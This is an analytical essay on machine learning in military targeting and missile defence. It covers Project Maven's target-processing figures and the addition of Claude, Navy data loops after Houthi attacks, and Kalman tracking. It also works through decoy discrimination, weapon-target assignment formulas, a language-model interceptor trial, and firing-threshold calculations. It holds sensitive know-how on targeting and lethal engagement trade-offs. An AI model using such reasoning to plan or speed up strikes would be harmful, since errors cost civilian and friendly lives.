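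Computer vision models, trained to recognise objects in pictures, search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. The user can then select the target and see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. An algorithm ranks the weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. These last steps go well beyond ordinary analysis and resemble weapon-target assignment and authorisation in missile defence, although a person makes each choice.

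Claude was the first large language model in the system. Analysts can ask it questions in plain English. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports them as fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 a day with it, and 5,000 a day after Claude was added to the system. The official's agency produced Maven's computer vision models, and neither Steckler nor CSIS explains how the targets were counted.

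It is also unclear what the figures count. Steckler writes of targeting processes, while Lungo's *Point, click, destroy*, a repost of a review of Manson's book, describes America identifying and hitting 5,000 targets a day. In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so the middle figure is plausible. Over the first 38 days they struck about 13,000, or some 340 a day, which is only about 7% of 5,000. The highest figure is probably the number of targets the system could process, since aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets would run short before US forces could strike that many each day.

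Machine learning may not account for all of the gain, either. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a job took 100 hours, a model that did the analysis instantly would save 3 hours. Software without machine learning that cut the gathering from 97 hours to 7 would make the whole job ten times faster. In practice, machine learning can also do some of the gathering, as when a computer vision model finds the useful minute in a day of video.

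CSIS also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that about 20 people using Maven matched the output of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but none of these figures, including the daily totals, measures the share of targets that were wrong.

### Missile data without the countdown

Some work on missile defence doesn't have to be finished in seconds. In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones. After an engagement, a US warship sent its recordings ashore, where specialists studied how the radar and the crew had performed. They sent back advice on settings and tactics, or a software update. The Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education* quotes a Navy captain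 who said that getting data to the specialists for feedback might once have taken 55 days and could now take 72 hours. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) puts the time at about 48 hours and reports that the Navy went through this process 55 times in 15 months.

The crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale had help even sooner. According to Vice Admiral Brad Cooper's account in Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025), they used analysis from shore at least three times in the six to nine hours before a Houthi attack in November 2024, and adjusted their radar and tactics. Six hours is nearly a thousand times as long as the 22 seconds the ship in the earlier example had between detection and launch.

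Most of the officers and reporters who describe this faster analysis do not credit machine learning. Defense Daily credits wireless networks. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) reports that some of the lessons were basic, such as how crews set up their radar. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026), Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's combat system programmes, attributes the faster updates to automated testing and virtualised systems. Lockheed Martin, however, says that AI cut the processing of mission data from weeks of manual work to hours. If so, learned models first helped missile defence in a job much like Maven's, where a specialist has time to look at the output before anyone relies on it.

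### Six differences between the tasks

| Feature | Finding targets in images | Deciding whether to fire at a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled real data | Plentiful, and people can label more | Few real attacks, and most recordings lost |
| Feedback | Seconds, when an analyst corrects a label | After an attack, then two or three days |
| Time for a person to check | As long as commanders allow | Seconds or minutes |
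| Cost of one error | Small if someone catches it, deaths if not | Possibly deaths at once |
| Method without learning | People watching video | Good equations for tracking, weaker ones for decoys |
| Changing the software | Fairly easy, except on classified networks | Slow, because of certification |

Training one of Maven's algorithms might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to Lungo. Such images are plentiful. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Labelling can also be simple, since a person can identify a truck just by looking at it. Missile defence has far fewer examples to learn from. Cooper counted 170 Houthi attacks on US warships in 15 months, in what another admiral thought was the Navy's most intense fighting of this kind since the Second World War. Each attack produces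 many radar returns, but those from the same missile are so alike that a model learns little from each additional one.

U.S. Naval Institute's *Red Sea Combat Generates High Velocity Learning* explains that before the Navy fought in the Red Sea, its best knowledge of how such waters affect radar came from computer simulations and from exercises off Virginia and California, where conditions are easier. Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks* (2024) reports that the Red Sea engagements and the defence of Israel against Iran in April 2024 supplied real data for improving radars.

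Ships also lose most of the data they record, because they have room to store only a tiny part of it. Each warship produces about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, a Navy technology officer told Inside Defense (2024). DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* describes a new kit for collecting this data continuously. Nearly all of the recordings will show waves, birds, merchant ships and airliners. They can be used to train a model to recognise ordinary traffic, but they will contain very few missiles. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists further obstacles to military training data: it may be secret, an enemy may corrupt it, and the Navy may have to stage an exercise to get it.

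Image analysis provides feedback more quickly than missile defence. An analyst may reject hundreds of yellow boxes drawn by the software in a shift, and engineers can use each correction for training. A missile defence crew has to wait for an attack. The result of an attempted interception is often clearer, though, since the incoming missile either breaks up or keeps coming. Video of a collapsed building shows that the bomb hit, but it may not show who was inside or whether the building was the right target.

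In missile defence, a learned model for tracking also has to beat equations that already work well. Iron Dome, for example, needs only equations of motion to predict where a rocket will land. Intelligence analysis had no equation for what a truck looks like from above, half hidden by trees, in any light. People had to watch the drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan themselves, and nobody ever watched some of it, so a computer vision model could make many mistakes and still be an improvement.

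Aegis software is slow to change because a fault could leave a crew defenceless. Lockheed Martin says that an update used to take weeks or months of certification and testing, and that its engineers now replace only the file of model weights and leave the certified program unchanged. This is quicker, but a new file can still change which tracks the system treats as threats, so it needs testing too. The company says it has automated those tests.

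Other remedies do not depend on machine learning. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, describes a "virtual twin" of Aegis that runs in the background on a ship and lets the crew test an update without changing the version used in combat. In a sponsored post on Breaking Defense, the makers of Aegis say that small certified updates reached ships in the Red Sea within days. Maven is easier to change, but even with Maven, Emil Michael complained that he could not just turn on another company's model, because fitting one into classified networks takes a lot of work.

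### When a mistake in analysis kills

Mistakes in missile defence are dangerous. Rear Admiral Pyle, speaking in CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea*, described crews who steam among merchant ships at night and "have to get it right every single time". Johnson rates military tactical decisions as more complex than loan approvals, medical treatment and self-driving cars, partly because the margin for error is so small. She does not rate intelligence analysis separately, but mistakes there can be dangerous too, because a mislabelled building may be bombed.

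On the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Steckler reports that it killed more than 175 children and teachers, while TechYes (2026), which reposted an article on Manson's book, reports more than 150 deaths. The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but it was listed online as a school and its playgrounds were visible on satellite images. Much of the press coverage asked whether Claude had hallucinated, or produced false information. In August 2026, Steckler wrote that the strike was under formal investigation and reported no finding about AI's part in it. The building's history would fit an out-of-date record, which could have misled a person as easily as a model.

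More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages about one every 86 seconds, almost exactly the time that Michael imagined for stopping a Chinese hypersonic missile. The comparison is rough, because many teams worked at once and planners had probably prepared part of the list before the war. Commanders also chose that pace and could have had people spend longer checking fewer targets, whereas a ship's crew can't slow down an incoming missile.

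A more accurate model can do more harm if people have less time to catch its mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model mislabels 20 of every 1,000 targets and analysts with enough time catch 19 of those mistakes, leaving one wrong strike. If a better model makes only 5 mistakes in 1,000 missile engagements, but a crew with a few seconds catches just one, four wrong shots get through. Analysis loses this advantage if commanders use all of the speed to strike more. At 100 targets a day, the first model and its analysts cause one wrong strike every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, they cause one a day, or ten a day if the analysts are so rushed that they catch only half of the mistakes.

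### Caution, physics and procurement

There are three common explanations for why missile defence adopted learned models more slowly. Armed forces may have feared deadly mistakes, had little to gain over physics-based methods, or been slow to buy and approve weapons.

Commanders seem to accept a fallible model as long as someone has time to catch its mistakes. This explains the order of adoption better than a general fear of deadly mistakes, which should have kept learned models out of targeting as well but did not. According to Lungo, Manson's book shows that Maven was meant from the start to speed up finding and striking targets, although Pentagon officials presented it as an intelligence tool. The military also did not wait for computer vision to become reliable. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

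For example, a defence official told Steckler that during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, but the captain's choice may also have been good sense. Sam Tangredi of the U.S. Naval War College told Defense One that a good commanding officer knows a high-technology system might fail when it is needed, and plans for that.

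If the physics explanation is right, learned models should come first to the steps where equations are weakest, and they seem to. Iris is meant to tell an airliner from an armed drone, and Lockheed Martin's main example is separating real threats from other tracks. Both tasks involve identifying objects, which cannot be done from trajectory alone. Lockheed Martin also claims better tracking, where equations are strong, but gives no figures for it. The physics explanation does not explain why learned models didn't enter service much earlier to deal with decoys, a problem that physics has never fully solved. Scarce data is probably a large part of the reason, and some of the other reasons may be secret.

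Slow procurement delays new weapons whether or not they use machine learning, and war shortens the delay. The Pentagon signed the contract for THAAD, an army system against ballistic missiles, in 1992. Testing began in 1995, and the manufacturer blamed a run of failures on rushed development and poor quality control. The first system entered service in 2008. In wartime the Navy has moved much faster. Dickinson gave the example of a defence against drones that the Navy developed and sent to ships already at sea.

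Procurement can explain why missile defence took a long time to adopt machine learning, but not why it took longer than intelligence analysis, because Maven had to get through the same bureaucracy. Maven lost Google, its early partner, in 2018 after employees protested, and the Pentagon moved to make it a formal budget programme only in March 2026. Yet it reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Missile defence took longer because its software can do more harm if it fails. Analysts could try Maven and ignore a bad label, whereas an update to Aegis changes the weapon that protects the ship.

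Steckler places slow procurement among eight barriers to military AI: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Because his main case is autonomous drones, the industrial barriers he describes matter less for software on a ship's computer. He argues that a war with a major power would quickly lower most of the barriers, but not all of the technical ones.

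The Pentagon is trying to remove several of these obstacles by order. Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and asks the military to reinvent how it works, as well as add AI to what it already does. If paperwork and habit are the main obstacles, learned models should soon become common in missile defence, but an order cannot supply recordings of attacks that never happened or make a learned tracker better than a good equation.

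In May 2025 the Pentagon tried to save time and money by cutting the staff of its operational testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Steckler thinks weaker testing could discourage adoption, because troops will not rely on a system they don't trust. The captain who put off the update in 2024 was already free to decline it.

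## Where a learned model saves time in an engagement

A learned model can shorten an engagement by computing an answer sooner than older software, by reaching the same certainty from fewer radar measurements, or by giving an officer less to read. Faster computing usually saves the least time, because the older programs already do most of their work in a fraction of a second. A radar may need several seconds to collect its measurements, and a person may need several more to take them in.

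Researchers have compared learned models with older methods in tracking, discrimination and weapon-target assignment. The results differ a good deal between these functions, largely because the older methods are much better at some than at others.

### Tracking and combining sensors

The standard method of tracking is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter holds an estimate of a missile's position and velocity, together with a figure for how far off that estimate is likely to be. Between radar measurements, it moves the estimate forward with an equation of motion and raises the likely error, because the missile may have turned. When a measurement arrives, it moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

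new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the square of the prediction's likely error, and R is the square of the measurement's. Suppose the filter predicts a range of 20,000 m, give or take 100 m, and the radar measures 20,150 m, give or take 50 m. K is then 10,000 / 12,500, or 0.8. The new estimate is 20,120 m, and its likely error falls to about 45 m. The same calculation combines measurements from two sensors if the 20,000 m comes from another ship's radar instead of a prediction. A computer does this in far less than a millisecond, so a learned model can't save useful time by doing it faster.

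A single equation of motion works badly when a missile swerves, so engineers run several tracking filters side by side, perhaps one for straight flight and one for turns, and give more weight to whichever has predicted best recently.

Tracking software must also work out which echo belongs to which missile. With two tracks and three new echoes in a scan, there are 13 possible matchings, allowing for false echoes and missiles that give no echo. In multiple-hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid set out in 1979, the program keeps several of these matchings, scores each against later measurements, and drops the unlikely ones. It has to drop them quickly, because five such scans would produce 13⁵, or 371,293, combinations. A large raid with many false echoes can therefore strain even a fast computer.

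Some recent learned trackers replace only one part of this system. Lim, Paek and Kong (2026) describe one for self-driving car radar in *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network*. They added a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to a set of parallel filters. The transformer predicts how far an object will move, while the ordinary equations of motion still keep the tracker stable and its workings understandable.

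Older methods do less well at finding a faint target among waves. The usual detector compares each cell of the radar picture with the average of the cells around it and reports any that stand out. With a low threshold it reports many waves as targets, and with a high one it misses faint targets. In *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar*, Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to detect targets instead. The team, from RMIT University in Melbourne and Australia's defence science agency, used 12,000 simulated radar maps for training and 3,000 for checking. They then ran both detectors on simulated sequences of 50 scans with three moving targets and fed the detections into the same tracking filter, repeating the test 100 times.

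The transformer did better whenever targets were present, most clearly with the faintest ones, whose echoes were on average only twice as strong as the clutter. The standard detector rarely found all three of these, even when the researchers gave the filter the targets' starting positions, and the transformer tracked them without that help. With no targets present, both methods produced similar numbers of false tracks.

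The transformer was also slower. It needed 0.66 seconds to process a scan, against 0.27 for the standard detector, and the full run of 50 scans took 81.9 seconds against 62.6. But a missile flying at 850 m/s covers a kilometre in 1.2 seconds, so if the transformer detects it one kilometre farther away, the defender gains three times the extra 0.4 seconds needed to process a scan. Tracks formed sooner with the transformer in most comparisons. A ship can't use it to detect a sea-skimming missile below the horizon, but may be able to confirm the missile sooner after it appears.

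These results come from simulations in which the targets stayed well apart and moved at a nearly constant velocity. The 50-scan runs took longer than 50 seconds with either detector. If the radar makes one scan a second, neither version of this research software would have kept up, and the learned detector would have fallen behind faster.

Learned models may be more useful against hypersonic gliders, which can change course throughout their flight. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) is one of a growing number of papers on training neural networks to forecast gliders' paths. A good forecast could let a defender launch earlier, towards where the glider will be. *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how quickly a target's acceleration is changing during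 the last part of the interceptor's flight. Better estimates could turn a near miss into a hit, but they wouldn't make the interceptor arrive sooner.

### Telling a warhead from a decoy

Tracking is little help with decoys in space, because a balloon and a warhead follow the same path. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense* adds that current sensors cannot tell them apart by shape because both are too small. Their infrared radiation may differ, and American tests of defences against long-range missiles seem to have relied on this, but an enemy can heat or cool a balloon to disguise it. According to *Estimating Shape and Micro-Motion Parameter of Rotationally Symmetric Space Objects*, even a fairly large object 100 km away usually takes up only one pixel of an infrared image. Researchers therefore study how that pixel's brightness changes as the object moves.

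Radar can sort an object's echo by distance, giving a profile of where along the object's length the strong reflections come from. The smallest distance the radar can separate is c / 2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the width of the band of frequencies it transmits. A bandwidth of 1 GHz divides the profile into 15 cm cells, so a 1.8 m cone pointing at the radar covers 12 of them. With a third of that bandwidth, the cone covers only 4.

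In the established approach, engineers choose features that ought to differ between warheads and decoys, such as length, the number of strong reflections, or the way an object spins. They estimate how often warheads and decoys have each feature, then combine the evidence statistically. Suppose one object in ten is a warhead and the rest are balloons, and that 80% of warheads spin steadily but only 10% of balloons do. An object that spins steadily then has a 47% chance of being a warhead, since 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 0.47. A second, independent clue of equal strength raises the chance to 88%, and a third raises it to 98%.

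Collecting those clues takes longer than combining them. If an object turns once every six seconds, a radar that has followed it for one second has recorded only a sixth of a turn. Several sensors can help by collecting different clues at once. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes a method that combines the results of several radars and gives more weight to those whose data looks more reliable at the time. The paper tests the method on simulated data.

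A deep learning classifier takes in the whole profile, or a series of profiles, and learns in training which patterns matter, so engineers don't need to choose the features. In *Radar HRRP Sequence Target Recognition Based on a Lightweight Spatiotemporal Fusion Network*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) built a model with two branches. One processes how the profile changes with the radar's angle on the target, and the other processes the pattern of reflections along the target's length. They kept the model small so that it could run in real time on a radar's limited computer.

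Li and colleagues report an accuracy above 93% when the signal was about 32 times as strong as the noise, and just under 80% when it was about three times as strong. In the harsher conditions, their model beat the baseline methods by 4 to 7%. But the datasets contain ground vehicles, not missiles. MSTAR holds real radar measurements of military vehicles, and CVDomes holds simulated echoes from civilian cars. Published work on warheads tends to rely on simulated data. *L1-Constrained Fractional-Order Gradient Descent for Axial Dimension Estimation of Conical Targets* deals with ballistic targets but uses simulated radar echoes, and Wei and colleagues' data were also simulated.

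Better accuracy can save time even if the program runs no faster. In an invented example, a classifier chooses between two equally likely answers, making one independent judgement every second. The crew waits until one answer leads by enough judgements to cut the chance of error to about 0.4%. If each judgement is right 75% of the time, one answer has to lead by five judgements, which takes about ten seconds on average. If each is right 80% of the time, a lead of four is enough, which takes less than seven seconds on average and so saves about three seconds.

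This only works if the errors are independent. If an enemy has shaped and heated a balloon to resemble a warhead, the classifier may make the same mistake every second, and waiting longer will make everyone more confident in the wrong answer. A real warhead in an unfamiliar position could be mistaken for a decoy.

A classifier can use only the differences that the sensor recorded. The United States built a radar in Alaska specifically for discrimination, but chose a lower frequency band to save money. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) notes that the higher band could resolve distances about three times more finely and that specialists usually consider it necessary for this task. The Pentagon is looking for better sensors as well as better software. In February 2026 it asked companies for sensors that could distinguish decoys from real missiles, and it hoped to demonstrate some in orbit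 within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

### Choosing which interceptor to fire

Weapon-target assignment has an exact mathematical form. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) traces it to a 1958 paper by the economist Alan Manne. The aim is to choose the values of xij that minimise the expected loss:

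minimise Σj Vj Πi (1 − pij)^xij

Threats are numbered j and interceptors i. Vj is the value of what the defender loses if threat j gets through, and pij is the probability that interceptor i destroys threat j if fired at it. The variable xij is 1 if the defender fires interceptor i at threat j and 0 if not, and each interceptor can be fired at only one threat. Each interceptor fired at threat j contributes a factor of 1 − pij, the chance that it fails. An interceptor not fired at threat j has xij = 0 and contributes a factor of 1. The product Π of these factors is the chance that the threat survives every shot, and Σ adds up the expected losses over all the threats.

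Suppose the defender has three interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, and faces two threats, worth 10 and 6. A threat survives one shot with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Firing two shots at the bigger threat and one at the smaller leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. Firing one at the bigger and two at the smaller leaves 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.09 = 3.54.

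| Shots at the threat worth 10 | Shots at the threat worth 6 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 |

Checking every possible assignment of interceptors to threats soon takes too long as their numbers grow. With 20 interceptors and 10 threats, the defender can send each interceptor to any of the 10 threats, which makes 10²⁰ possible assignments. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method always finds the best assignment quickly as the problem grows.

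A program often doesn't need to compare all 10²⁰ options. If all 20 interceptors are equally good against any given threat, only the number sent to each threat matters, and there are about 10 million ways to divide them. An even faster shortcut is to assign interceptors one at a time, each to the threat where it would reduce the expected loss most. In the small example, the first interceptor goes to the bigger threat, where it reduces the expected loss by 7, compared with 4.2 for the smaller one. A second interceptor at the bigger threat would reduce the loss by only 2.1, so it goes to the smaller threat instead. The third goes to the bigger threat, where it reduces the loss by 2.1, compared with 1.26 for the smaller one. This gives the lowest possible expected loss, 2.7, and the same method would need at most about 2,100 comparisons for the larger problem.

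The shortcut always finds the best answer when the interceptors are alike, but it can fail badly when they are not. Suppose two threats are each worth 10. Launcher A has a 0.9 chance of stopping the first and a 0.8 chance of stopping the second, while launcher B's chances are 0.8 and 0.1. The shortcut assigns A to the first threat because 0.9 is the highest figure, which leaves B for the second, and the expected loss is 10. Swapping the two launchers' targets cuts the loss to 4. A program can look for such swaps after the shortcut has finished, and will find this one immediately.

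*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortcut as near-optimal and fast, and adapts it for launchers that can't all send their data to one computer. Each unit calculates how much its best shot would improve the result and sends that figure to its neighbours, and the network accepts every proposed shot that doesn't conflict with another. In simulations, this version, which contains no learned model, found better assignments than two rival methods and needed less communication. Exact methods have improved too. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) cites one whose developers claim it solves large problems in seconds.

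*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, German Aerospace Center, 2025) tested a commercial language model, GPT-4o mini, in a simulation with ten interceptors, ten targets and three sites to protect. At each step, a program sent the model the distances, closing speeds, arrival times and priorities as text, and the model returned a list of ten numbers, one for each interceptor. The program checked the list, requested another if it was unusable, and switched to a conventional method after repeated errors. The interceptors destroyed all ten targets within 290 seconds, before any reached a protected site.

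Conventional methods did about as well in the same scenario. One of them, the Hungarian method of 1955, finds the best one-to-one pairing of interceptors with targets. Its work grows with the cube of the number of pairs, so ten pairs take on the order of 1,000 steps, which is negligible for a modern computer. The language model took 1 to 2 seconds per query, so it made the pairing slower without improving the result.

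It is hard to tell how much the language model contributed even to the good result. The procedure Autenrieb and Ostermann describe uses the Hungarian method for the starting assignment. They then prompted the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, and the targets did not manoeuvre. A program that returned the same list every time might have done just as well. Autenrieb and Ostermann see two advantages in using the model: nobody has to set the relative weights of distance and priority by hand, and each answer comes with a short explanation. They also point out that assignments usually need updating only every second or two. They leave a thorough comparison with conventional methods to future work.

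A fair comparison of solvers has to include the quality of their answers as well as the time they take. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (2026) proposes counting a learned solver as more efficient only if its answers are about as good as the conventional solver's. Without this condition, a model could rank as more efficient by giving bad answers quickly.

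Learned models may help more when the defender must hold interceptors back for a later wave. Each shot then affects every later one, and the number of possible situations grows too fast for exact calculation. In reinforcement learning, software improves its choices by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and most of this training can take place before the battle. Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, reviewed 20 such applications for a NATO research group, from long-term planning to the use of forces. Written policies are an alternative here too. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* recommends one rule for a defender who wants to stop an attack as quickly as possible and another for one who wants to save interceptors.

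All these methods depend on the values and probabilities they receive. In the example with three interceptors, suppose the threat worth 10 is really a decoy. The supposedly best assignment wastes two shots on the decoy and leaves an expected loss of 1.8 from the real threat. A defender who knew this would fire all three shots at the real threat and cut the expected loss to 0.16. Better discrimination would help this defender far more than a better assignment program.

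### The Pentagon's five-second limit

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for AI software that would combine sensor data into a current picture of missile and space threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. According to the request, existing tools do poorly at distinguishing objects that are close together, tracking new threats and keeping threat models up to date.

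The software is meant to describe threats, not to fire at them. It should attach a confidence score to each alert and work with a person in the loop, with a person on the loop, or automatically. Companies must show that their products are significantly faster and more accurate than existing systems. Peck's account doesn't say how fast the existing systems are, so the five-second limit doesn't show how much time the software would save.

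Whether five seconds is short enough depends on the threat. It is less than 0.3% of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight and about 6% of Michael's 90 seconds. For the ship with 22 seconds to launch against a fast sea-skimming missile, it is nearly a quarter of the time. If the captain wanted time for a second shot, only 2 seconds would be available, and even the preferred limit would use them up.

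The software is also designed for less data than the sensors record. Its normal load is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, about as much as one ordinary video stream, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. A warship that produces 150 terabytes of raw data a day generates about 100 gigabytes a minute. Other programs would have to detect and track objects before this one could combine the results, and their delays would add to the five seconds.

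### A budget of 90 seconds

Michael never said how his 90 seconds would divide between the steps. Suppose tracking takes 15 seconds, identification (including discrimination) 20, authorisation 20 and the interceptor's flight 35. Assignment takes less than a second, so this breakdown omits it. These figures are invented, and some of the steps would overlap in a real engagement.

| Step | Original (seconds) | Identification halved | Human approval removed |
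|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Identification | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Authorisation | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Interceptor flight | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 |

A learned model that halves identification time saves 10 seconds, while removing human approval saves 20. Even instant identification would save only 20 seconds, the full length of that step. Both changes in the table together reduce the total to 60 seconds, more than half of which is the interceptor's flight.

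Launching an interceptor sooner brings the interception forward by less than the time saved. If the defender launches 10 seconds earlier, a missile approaching at 850 m/s is 8.5 km further away, so an interceptor flying at 1,200 m/s needs about 4 more seconds to meet it. The interception therefore happens only about 6 seconds earlier and 5 km further out. This may be enough to keep debris away from a town, but it isn't always enough for a second shot.

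Part of the tracking time depends on how fast the radar turns, which no detector can change. Suppose the 15 seconds consist of five scans, three seconds apart. A learned detector that forms a reliable track after four scans saves three seconds but adds perhaps 0.4 seconds of computing. It could save more with a faint target, which the standard detector might miss for several scans, and almost nothing with a strong one.

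A learned model could directly save the most time in identification, but only if the sensor has recorded enough to tell the objects apart. In space, decoys can make identification take minutes instead of seconds, so halving that time might save more than the entire 90 seconds, although the defender usually has more time to spare there. Phalanx has very little time, but it applies only a few written rules to a missile's speed and course, so a model would save hardly any.

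Assigning interceptors is already so quick that a learned model could save almost no time, and a language model that takes two seconds to answer would slow it down. If learning helps here at all, it will probably be by choosing better which interceptors to keep for later, which would reduce the number of missiles that get through rather than the time per decision.

Authorisation could take less time without being removed. If the officer spends 12 of the 20 seconds reading screens and 8 deciding, a display that halved the reading time would save 6 seconds. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) claims that AI can put the most important details first and reduce the burden on operators, but gives no measurements of how much sooner they decide. The crew could also save some of the same time without a learned model, by starting to consider the shot while the software is still identifying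 the target.

Guetlein, Michael and others could gain 20 seconds by removing human approval, but that saving doesn't depend on machine learning either. Patriot's automatic mode, which uses written rules, has offered it since the 1980s. A learned model could make commanders more willing to remove human approval if it identified threats so well that the officer's check added little. Removing the check would then save more time than the model itself did, but the defender would depend entirely on the model being right.

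## What a wrong shot costs, and when it is right to fire

A crew that waits until it is certain what a track is will sometimes wait too long to stop a missile. How sure it should be before firing depends on how many lives each kind of mistake would take. A short calculation turns those numbers into a threshold, the lowest probability of a real threat at which firing loses fewer lives, on average, than holding fire.

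### The firing threshold

Let P be the probability that the object is hostile, k the chance that the interceptor works, L the loss if a real threat gets through, and F the loss from a wrong shot. If the defender holds fire, the expected loss is PL. If the defender fires, a real threat gets through only when the interceptor fails, but the shot may destroy something harmless, so the expected loss is

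P(1 − k)L + (1 − P)F

Firing is the better choice when this is smaller than PL, which simplifies to

P > F / (F + kL)

Suppose a missile would kill all 300 people on a ship and the interceptor works 70% of the time. Then kL is 210 lives. If the track might instead be a friendly jet with two people on board, the threshold is 2 / 212, or just under 1%. If it might be an airliner carrying 290 people, the number killed when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot one down in 1988, the threshold is 290 / 500, or 58%. A 20% chance that the track is a missile therefore justifies firing in the first case but not in the second.

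Because the threshold for jets is low, by this calculation the ship with the two-weight model should have fired at the friendly jet that scored 0.75, instead of waiting for a score of 0.9.

The threshold also depends heavily on L. If the missile would kill 40 of the crew instead of all 300, the threshold rises to 7% for the jet and 91% for the airliner. But only the ratio of F to L matters. Multiplying both by 1,000 does not change the threshold, so high stakes alone are not a reason to fire or to wait.

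The formula counts all lives equally, whereas the laws of war require commanders to check that a target is military and to take precautions to spare civilians. It also leaves out how a foreign government might respond to a wrong shot, and the risk that firing an interceptor now may leave the defender without one later.

### Alarms when attacks are rare

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if few of the tracks it examines are hostile. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and the classifier catches 99% of threats but also raises an alarm for 1% of everything else. For 100,000 tracks, the results are:

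| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9%. That is well above the threshold for firing when the contact might be a friendly jet, and well below it when the contact might be an airliner. If every false alarm were a two-seat jet, firing at all of them would save about 20,800 sailors and kill about 2,000 friendly aviators, so firing is right by the formula. But no navy would accept shooting down ten of its own aircraft for every missile it engaged, and its pilots would refuse to fly near its ships long before losses reached that level.

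A second, equally accurate check with independent errors would raise the share of alarms that are right from 9% to 91%, but it would take time. If half of the tracks are hostile, as they might be in a heavy raid, the same classifier's alarms are right 99% of the time even without a second check. This is a good argument for Guetlein's plan to automate more as an attack grows, as long as nobody misjudges its size.

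Patriot faced this problem in Iraq in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriot also fired at two friendly aircraft, killing three of their crew. About 60 batteries were deployed, so they could have observed friendly aircraft almost 2.5 million times. An error rate of one in a million would then have caused two or three wrong identifications. Yet two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report calls unacceptable.

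The Army did not have to accept aircrew deaths in order to stop missiles, though it might have defended that record by counting only lives, since a single missile could have killed more than three people. The Defense Science Board found that the IFF equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and recommended repairing it and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. Both measures would improve the evidence without shortening the time to decide.

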